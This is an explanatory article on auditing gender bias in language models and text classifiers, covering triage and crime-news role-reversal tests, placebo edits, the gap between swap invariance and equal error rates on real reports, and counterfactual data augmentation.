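Those leans are unlikely to be chance, but some may not be about gender. Most of the original titles were neutral, and many of the gendered versions add a word, as in "Male Judge" and "Female Judge". If "Male Judge" is the rarer phrase, a model might score it as less trustworthy because it is unusual. This effect would recur across many statements and look like a bias against men. Comparing "Male Judge" with an equally unusual but irrelevant phrase would help separate the two explanations.

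### New names and new genders in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* shows even more clearly that how often a model flips is separate from the direction of its flips. Five models rated the urgency of 9,346 emergency cases, each with a male and a female version. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs, but it rated the woman as less urgent almost as often as the man. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12.0% of pairs, but it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man.

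The main test changed both the patient's gender and first name. For two models, the team also tried each change separately. The ratios show how many times the woman was rated less urgent for each time the man was:

| Edit | DeepSeek: flips | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini: flips | Gemini: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gender and new name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| New gender, same name | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
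| New name, same gender | 9.9% | – | 18.5% | – |

The last row is a placebo in which one name replaces another from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, both common among Black women. For DeepSeek, this caused nearly as many flips as changing both gender and name. Most of DeepSeek's 12.0% could therefore be a reaction to any new name, but that wouldn't explain why the flips lean so strongly against women. They leaned less strongly when the patient kept the old name, perhaps because the name and gender conflict in a description like "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

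Gemini's results are stranger because each change alone caused more flips than both together. The team suggests that the model's answers are more stable when the name and gender match. A simpler explanation is that the single-change cases went through a different online service from the main test. Running 499 identical cases twice on one service changed only two ratings, but this doesn't show how much the two services differ.

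### Placebos for a crime report

A role-reversal test on crime news needs several placebos because each rules out a different explanation:

| Placebo | Example | What it rules out if the role reversal has a clearly larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, second run | the same report | random variation between runs |
| Changed weekday or street | Tuesday becomes Wednesday | a reaction to any small change of detail |
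| New names, same gender | Daniel becomes Matthew | a reaction to any new name |
| Matched paraphrase | "flat" becomes "apartment" | a reaction to this amount of rewording |

Rerunning the same text is too weak a check on its own. In Yang and colleagues' medical study, the effect of the edit exceeded the random variation between repeated runs in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. It also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase in only two of those 14, though the two comparisons used different statistics. The repeated verdicts in Sharma and colleagues' blame study are this weaker kind of check, and the partner-violence study had no placebo.

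The weekday is the easiest detail to change, but moving an attack from Friday evening to Tuesday evening could make a drunken quarrel seem less typical. A street name can suggest a rich or poor area, so a tester should replace it with one from a similar neighbourhood.

These edits are also too small to be the only placebo. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested a search model that scores how well professional profiles match a query. Swapping one name for another moved the score by 11.4% on average, swapping invented strings moved it by 13.7%, and swapping numbers moved it by only 1.5%. A gender swap that includes a new name would therefore move the score much more than a changed number would, even if gender didn't matter. Kong also warns that such control edits may not be socially neutral.

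Swapping in new names of the same gender is a fairer comparison. In *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an experiment on job applications, ChatGPT's scores differed more between names within an ethnic and gender group than between the groups. For example, two Central African men's names averaged 62.6 and 69.7. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend using several names per group for this reason. Someone testing a crime news classifier this way could then check whether the reversal gap is larger than the differences between names of the same gender.

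The paraphrase takes the most work. Reversing the roles in the report about Daniel Price and his sister changes nine of its 64 words, so the paraphrase should also change nine and leave the gender words alone:

> Daniel Price, 31, stabbed his sister in the kitchen of their apartment on Friday evening. His sister had told him to move out, and Price had been drinking. A neighbour, Peter Shaw, stated he heard the victim yelling and forced open the door. Police arrested Price in the road, where he was still gripping the knife. His sister is in hospital with severe wounds.

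The tester should make the same nine changes in all four versions, partly because the classifier may be more stable on one version than on another. If it labels the M→F version "partner violence" in 50% of runs and the F→M version in 60%, the labels for the two versions will differ half the time. The labels from two runs of the M→F version will also differ half the time, so a placebo applied only to that version would hide the effect of the swap.

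Second, the paraphrased set can serve as a repeat of the test. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the sentence templates from earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. The measured bias fell by as much as 81% in one task and rose by as much as 162% in another. If the reversal gap for crime reports is five points in the original wording and one point in the paraphrase, the tester should publish both figures.

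Sometimes an edit has an effect that a placebo edit doesn't. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" at the same place in otherwise identical inputs to five models. On average, "Black" raised the models' F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008.

### Is a paraphrase an arbitrary baseline?

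One objection is that nobody has shown that a paraphrase is the right comparison. "Severe wounds" may sound worse than "serious injuries", and a man "gripping" a knife may seem more dangerous than one "holding" it. A "fairly intense ache" could be slightly worse than a "somewhat intense" one. If the placebo changes the meaning, some of the changed answers may be correct, which would make the baseline for the gender swap too high.

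Yang and colleagues accept this. They call the paraphrase "just one specific choice of null" and say that their test would be too cautious if the paraphrase changed the meaning. A nonsignificant result therefore shows only that the test didn't distinguish the effect of the gender swap from that of the paraphrase. They mainly argue that testers need some comparison, because testers without one are assuming that a harmless edit would change nothing. They suggest that future work could define a range of acceptable edits and compare the gender swap with that range.

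Their results show that the choice of placebo matters. They also tried a simpler placebo, a fixed sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. Colourful language changed the larger Llama model's answers about managing at home ten percentage points more often than this sentence did, but only two points more often than a matched paraphrase. The effect of gender swaps wasn't significant against either placebo, so that finding depends less on the baseline. Someone testing a crime news classifier can likewise report the effect of role reversal against each placebo separately.

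Another objection is that reacting to synonyms doesn't excuse a classifier for treating men and women differently. If it drops a report because of a pronoun, the report is lost whether the cause is gender bias or general instability. But the remedy depends on the cause. When flips are common and go equally in both directions, developers could average the classifier's scores over several paraphrases. Averaging would do little about a consistent lean against one gender, because the lean would affect the score of every paraphrase.

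## Unedited crime news and what edited pairs leave out

A role reversal changes only the words that show gender. But if journalists write differently about women who kill men than about men who kill women, real reports will differ in much more than names and pronouns, and a classifier can react to those other differences too.

### How newspapers describe violent men and women

The evidence on crime coverage is limited and mixed. Wozniak and McCloskey's *Fact or Fiction?* (2010) compared US newspaper articles about partner killings by women and by men. According to Whaley's *Battered in the Media*, they read 100 reports and expected female perpetrators to get more coverage. They found no extra coverage, and no sign that the articles explained or described the killings in ways that favoured male perpetrators. But the articles more often portrayed female victims as innocent.

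That difference isn't necessarily unfair. Some women kill a partner who has abused them for years, and an accurate report will mention the abuse.

Other studies found larger differences or looked at only one side. Carlyle, Scarduzio and Slater (2014), in *Media Portrayals of Female Perpetrators of Intimate Partner Violence*, examined 395 articles from a representative sample of daily newspapers and found that coverage of male and female perpetrators differed in several areas. Hanson and Lysova (2023), in *The Father, the Son, and the Abuser*, read 203 articles from 2019 about men killed by female partners. Some articles recognised the man as a victim, but the coverage tended to blame him for his own death. Hanson and Lysova didn't include articles about female victims, so their study can't show that newspapers blame male victims more than female victims.

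Liwanag-Geronca and Enriquez (2026), in *Framing criminality in Philippine digital news*, compared three reports about male offenders with three about female offenders, all from one news site. They conclude that the reports on men emphasise courts and procedures, while those on women are more personal and moralising. Six reports can't support such a general claim. Even if all three reports on women were more personal than all three on men, chance would produce a complete split like that, in either direction, one time in ten.

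The crimes differ too. All three women were in the news for corruption, while the men's cases were a rape and murder, an investment fraud and a corruption case. The most frequent word in the men's reports is "KAPA", the organisation behind the fraud, so a single case strongly influences the result.

### Men hit, women accuse

The largest study, Klenner's *Sentiment Inference and Gender Classification for Gender Profiling*, covers three Swiss newspapers from 2004 to 2022. It used a program to find who does what to whom in German sentences. Nouns for women made up 18.3% of the nouns for men and women, so without any imbalance in roles, they should also make up about 18.3% of the nouns for people who hit, blame or help someone. Klenner tested this for 380 verbs.

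For 72 of the verbs, the gender mix of the people doing the action differed significantly from that baseline. Male nouns were over-represented as the doers for verbs such as "beat", "kill" and "rape". Female nouns were over-represented as the doers for only 11 verbs, eight of them verbs of communication, such as "accuse" and "blame". Female nouns were also over-represented as targets for 20 verbs, 19 of which described physical acts.

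Men were overrepresented as the doers and women as the targets of eleven verbs, including "murder", "shoot" and "harass". Only "denounce", "incriminate" and "accuse" showed the opposite pattern.

With so many tests, up to 19 verbs among the doers and as many among the targets could be significant by chance alone, but those verbs wouldn't divide so clearly into violence and accusation.

Klenner avoids the word "bias" because the counts can't show whether the newspapers distort events or report them accurately. A classifier trained on these newspapers would learn the pattern either way. The imbalance also seems much smaller in news as a whole. In 10,019 texts from 2023, *Fair Play in the Newsroom* (2025) found that people referred to as "she" filled 38% of subject roles and 42% of object roles.

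### A reversed report may resemble no real one

Here are three invented openings:

> **Original M→F:** A man stabbed his wife to death on Tuesday. Neighbours described the victim, a mother of two, as warm and generous.

> **Reversed to F→M:** A woman stabbed her husband to death on Tuesday. Neighbours described the victim, a father of two, as warm and generous.

> **Original F→M:** A man died on Tuesday after an incident at the flat he shared with his wife. Police had visited the address several times.

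A role-reversal test compares the first two texts. If newspapers tend to write about male victims in the style of the third, the classifier will rarely process anything like the second text when it is in use. In that case, a small reversal gap shows that the classifier handles an unusual text well, but not how it handles the reports that newspapers print about men.

The third text also has fewer signs of partner violence. It doesn't say that the wife, or anyone else, attacked him. A classifier could therefore give it a low score even if gender words had no effect on the score.

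Gao and colleagues' annotation scheme for feminicide news covers several such cues: active sentences that stress the perpetrator's responsibility, passive ones that excuse it, sensational language, irrelevant details about the victim, and whether the victim appears powerless. Changing "he" to "she" leaves all of these as they were.

### Passing every swap and still missing more men

A classifier of partner violence that ignores gender words would give both versions of every pair the same score, so its reversal gap and flip rate would be zero. It could still find 90% of the attacks that newspapers describe clearly and 40% of those they describe vaguely.

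Now suppose it reads 1,000 real reports of men attacking female partners and 1,000 of women attacking male partners. The newspapers describe 10% of the attacks on women vaguely, and 60% of the attacks on men:

| Description | Attacks on women | Found | Attacks on men | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 810 | 400 | 360 |
| Vague | 100 | 40 | 600 | 240 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **850 (85%)** | **1,000** | **600 (60%)** |

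The 25-point difference equals the effect of vague writing on the classifier (50 points) multiplied by the difference in how often the two kinds of report are vague (0.5). Gender words don't contribute to it, and testing more pairs wouldn't reveal the problem.

A researcher who used the classifier to compare the two kinds of attack would count 42% more female victims than male ones, even though the actual numbers are equal. The count would be wrong even if the newspapers were at fault and the classifier were fair.

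The two standards at work here are invariance, which requires the same answer for both versions of a pair, and equal error rates, which concern different reports of real events:

> P(label is "yes" | M→F, correct answer is "yes") = P(label is "yes" | F→M, correct answer is "yes")

The probability on each side is the true-positive rate, or how often the classifier assigns a label to reports that should have it. The full standard, equalised odds, also requires equal false-positive rates.

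Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, built a real classifier much like the invented one. It predicted people's occupations from word counts in their online biographies, and they set the weight of every word on their list of gender indicators to zero. Swapping those words then had no effect for any of the 28 occupations. For most occupations, though, the model still recognised the men and women in them at different rates, because other words in the biographies also vary with gender.

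These other words can account for most of a gap. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) trained a stronger classifier on similar biographies. The typical difference between its true-positive rates for men and women was 14.3 percentage points, and still 11.2 after they removed gender indicators such as pronouns.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, explain the general problem using photographs of faces. Hair length is correlated with sex, but a beard doesn't cause short hair, so a careful edit that adds a beard doesn't change the hair. A classifier that relies on hair length can therefore pass a test with edited photos and still make different numbers of mistakes on real men and women.

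They prove that, under certain assumptions, if a classifier passes every swap, its error gap can't exceed the largest change that such a correlated feature can cause in its predictions. In the invented example, vagueness corresponds to hair length. It can change the detection rate by 50 points, so the gap of 25 points is within the limit. A tester could use this result by rewriting clear reports vaguely and measuring how much the score falls, because vagueness can't cause a large gap if the score barely falls.

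### Equal error rates with a failed swap test

The opposite can happen too. Suppose another classifier does react to gender words, finding ten percentage points fewer attacks when the text has a female perpetrator and a male victim. Suppose also that newspapers cover attacks on men mainly when they are serious, so that these reports tend to be more detailed:

| | Attacks on women | Attacks on men |
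|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are detailed | 50% | 75% |
| Detection rate, detailed reports | 90% | 80% |
| Detection rate, brief reports | 50% | 40% |
| **Overall detection rate** | **70%** | **70%** |

The classifier detects the same share of attacks on men and women, but reversing the roles in any set of M→F reports would lower the detection rate by ten percentage points. Reports of attacks on men happen to include more detail, which hides this effect. If a newspaper began to cover minor attacks on men, the error rates for male and female victims would differ, even with no change to the classifier.

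The two measures can give opposite results. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments. Its detection rate was 2.8 percentage points lower for unedited toxic comments about women than for those about men. When they changed the gender words in the same comments, the rate was 2.3 points higher for the female versions.

They then gave some training comments more weight to balance the two genders. On real comments, the detection rate became 2.1 points higher for those about women than for those about men, and the gap between swapped versions grew to 4.9 points.

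Which measure matters more depends on the use. Someone who compares numbers of male and female victims needs similar error rates for both on real reports. A regulator who grades individual articles against a written rule needs the classifier to apply that rule equally when only the genders differ. Since neither result predicts the other, a tester should measure both.

### Error rates on real articles

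Researchers can measure error rates without editing any articles, but they need real F→M reports, the gender and role of each person, and the correct label for every article. F→M reports are usually the scarcest of these. If a classifier detects 30 of 50 attacks on men, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Correct labels can be hard to get. In the invented example, people who read only the articles might mark all the vague ones "unclear", and the tester might then exclude them. The classifier would find 90% of the remaining attacks on both women and men, so the 25-point gap would disappear from the results.

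To avoid this, the tester needs another source for what happened, such as court or police records. This could matter a great deal for partner violence. In Wozniak and McCloskey's study, every article was about a partner killing, but 72% didn't mention domestic violence.

Missing a vaguely described attack is a mistake only if the classifier is meant to find real cases of partner violence, not just to label what an article states.

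Error rates can't show why a gap exists. Attacks on men and women may differ in the weapon, the injury and the relationship between attacker and victim, and newspapers may cover them at different lengths. A tester can limit the comparison to stabbings that caused serious injuries, for example, but each restriction leaves fewer reports. Matching reports on clarity would be a mistake if the aim is to measure the total gap, because it would remove one of the gap's causes.

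### Picking test articles by their gender words

Most collections of text don't record anyone's gender. Sobhani and Delany (2024) use identity-term sampling to fill it in in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*. A program counts gendered words such as "he", "wife" and "brother" in each text and labels the text with the gender that has more of them. It drops texts with a tie or no such words. A more elaborate version looks for grammatical patterns such as "the man" or "she thought".

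The simple count was right for 99.9% of the biographies to which it assigned a gender, but for only 89% of online comments, which more often mention several people. In a set of conversations about people with Wikipedia biographies, it could assign a gender to only 45%, probably because many of the conversations used names, which the program doesn't recognise, instead of pronouns.

Labelling each text with one gender isn't enough for a crime report. In the M→F version of the report about Daniel Price and his sister, the program would count six male words and three female ones and label the text "male". In the F→M version, it would count five female words and four male ones, one of which refers to the neighbour, and label the text "female". The label matches the perpetrator both times, but only because the report has more words for the perpetrator's gender.

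The method could still provide a first selection for crime news. The tester would need to add the names and count words separately for the perpetrator and the victim, using mentions marked the same way as when preparing pairs.

The main advantage of unedited crime news is that the test texts are real. Sobhani and Delany also tested three hate-speech classifiers on sentences made from templates. Average accuracy was 81% to 93% on real texts but 69% to 79% on the template sentences. A gender gap on template sentences may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on the texts a classifier was built for.

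On real texts, the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts were about women, which made accuracy on those posts 8 to 11 percentage points lower. Two classifiers that separated real news headlines from fake ones had much smaller gaps, between 0.5 and 4.7 points. Headlines are closer to crime reports in style than posts are, but detecting fake news is quite different from detecting violence.

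### Rewrites that also change correlated details

Another option is to use a model to determine what else should change along with gender. Avitan and colleagues turn biographies into embeddings, then shift the embeddings of men's biographies until their average and spread match those of women's. A second model turns each shifted embedding back into text.

The new texts often change more than pronouns. In biographies of doctors, "Dr." often became "Ms". One lawyer's biography mentioned only "a variety of different issues", but the version rewritten to be about a woman listed employment law and family law among her practice areas.

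For crime news, such a rewrite might make a report about a female victim read more like newspaper reports about male victims, including their vagueness. It could reveal a problem that a word swap misses. But if the score changed, the tester wouldn't know which of the many edits caused it.

The rewrite might also change the crime being described. When Avitan and colleagues turned women's biographies into men's, "abuse" was among the words whose frequency fell the most. If a rewrite dropped that word from a report of partner violence, the correct label could change.

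The method also has technical problems. The model that turns embeddings back into text sometimes changes numbers and places even when the embedding is unchanged. The experiments used passages of at most 64 tokens, and the Price report is longer than that. Human readers saw the intended gender in 82% of the biographies rewritten from female to male and 86% of those rewritten from male to female.

Lemberger and Saillenfest edit a text's embedding and have the classifier score it directly, without converting it back to text. They split the embedding into a part that a linear model could use to predict gender and a part that it couldn't. They keep the second part and replace the first with the value that would be typical, given the second part, for a text about the other gender.

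Their method can handle a feature with more than two values, so in principle it could use M→F, F→M, M→M and F→F. The tester would need labelled examples of all four and access to the classifier's internals, which companies rarely give for their prompted models. The method also assumes that gender is encoded linearly. And because it produces no edited text, nobody can check by reading that the crime is still the same.

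### Reports that never enter the test

Reports with several victims, a pregnancy or a famous perpetrator are too hard to swap, and so are some reports about women who kill abusive partners. Whaley collected 19 articles, most of them about such killings, and seven mentioned battered woman syndrome, a term lawyers use in self-defence cases for the psychological effects of repeated abuse. Swapping the gender would give "battered man syndrome", a term hardly any newspaper uses.

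A classifier could treat men and women equally in reports of simple stabbings and very differently in reports of long-term abuse. If the abuse reports drop out, the test will understate the classifier's bias. The tester can check for this without editing anything by comparing error rates on the reports that stayed in and those that dropped out, separately for M→F and F→M.

Some reports drop out even earlier, when researchers collect the articles. The Swiss team behind the 27-criteria grading system searched for terms such as "domestic violence" and "family drama". An article that calls an attack on a man "an incident at a flat" wouldn't match either term. If vague reports are more common for male victims, such a search misses many reports about men. A random sample of all crime articles would avoid this, but people would have to read far more articles to find the relevant ones.

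### People who are neither men nor women

In the four-version design, each party is either a man or a woman. Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, added gender-neutral wording to a test of abusive-language classifiers. They rewrote some training tweets in gender-neutral language and created 1,002 test sentences each for male, female and neutral wording. The bias they measured on neutral sentences was closer to the bias on male sentences than on female ones.

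Averaging a classifier's results for men and women doesn't reliably predict how it will treat gender-neutral wording. Adding a neutral option for both the perpetrator and the victim would require nine versions of each crime report instead of four.

Writing them is difficult in English because "they" is ambiguous. The Price report would include the sentence "Police arrested Price in the street, where they were still holding the knife", which could mean that the police had the knife. The tester would have to repeat "Price" in all nine versions.

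Readers also can't tell from neutral wording that someone is non-binary, since a writer may use "they" without knowing or mentioning the person's gender. Adding "who is non-binary" states this explicitly, but the other versions would then need a phrase of similar length.

The test can also record the wrong gender for transgender people, because testers normally take each person's gender from the article, and the article may be wrong. If a newspaper calls a murdered trans woman "he", the test would count her as a male victim. Gao and colleagues' annotation scheme has a category for articles that misrepresent someone's gender identity.

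### Training on swapped text

A developer whose classifier fails the test can add a gender-swapped copy of each training text, with the same label, and train the classifier again. This method, called counterfactual data augmentation, suits only labels that should stay the same after a swap. It usually improves the test result, partly because the training and the test involve the same kind of edit, but its effect on unedited texts is less certain.

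Chen and colleagues measured both. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, ignoring direction:

| Task and model | Swapped pairs: before | After | Real texts: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, BERT | 1.46 | 0.14 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Occupations, ALBERT | 2.57 | 0.21 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Toxic comments, BERT | 2.33 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Harmless comments, BERT | 0.73 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

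In the occupation task, training on swapped biographies removed more than 90% of the gap between swapped versions. The gap on real biographies fell by about 13% for BERT and 7% for ALBERT, and both changes are small enough to be variation between training runs. The gap on real harmless comments grew slightly, though again by no more than the usual variation.

Jung and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs. They trained a classifier to give the same answer for a face and an edited version with different sex characteristics. After this training, its answers for hair colour changed in 2.5% of pairs instead of 10.3%, but its largest difference in error rates between men and women in unedited photographs rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. In a smaller test on whether people were smiling, the difference rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

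They attribute this to the classifier coming to rely more on correlated features such as hair length. Similarly, a crime news classifier that can no longer use "he" and "she" might rely more on phrases that newspapers use mainly for one gender.

Other experiments were more successful. Sobhani and Delany added swapped texts to the training data of their three hate-speech classifiers and measured the gaps on real posts. Five of the six gaps shrank, one of them from 10.9 to 6.8 points, and average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Swapping only the posts in which their program had found a gender worked about as well and needed much less extra data. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports that simple pronoun swaps reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 7.2 to 0.7 points but also lowered overall accuracy.

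The difference may lie in what the classifiers had learned. Hate-speech classifiers often react directly to words such as "women", so weakening that reaction should reduce real mistakes. Occupation classifiers can also use many other clues that correlate with gender. Sobhani and Delany also tested on posts with explicit gender words, where swapped training data should help most. For crime news, the effect of swapped training data would depend on whether the classifier reacts mainly to "he" and "she" or to the way newspapers write about men and women. Nobody seems to have measured this.

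Combining swapped text with balanced training data looks more promising. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT this way, the gap on swapped biographies fell from 1.46 to 0.15 points and the gap on real ones fell from 7.5 to 4.6, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement on real biographies came from balancing, which alone reduced the gap to 4.6 points.

Changing a general-purpose language model in this way is harder. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) swapped pronouns in training documents that mentioned certain professions, then repeated part of a model's training. They found that these documents didn't fully account for the model's gender bias. To change how such a model handles crime reports, a developer might therefore have to edit much more than the crime reports in its training data.

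Tests of a classifier trained on swapped text should use names and wording that weren't in the swapped copies. Otherwise, the classifier may pass because it has learned to ignore those particular words. The tests should also measure error rates again on unedited M→F and F→M reports, since a better result on the edited pairs may not carry over.
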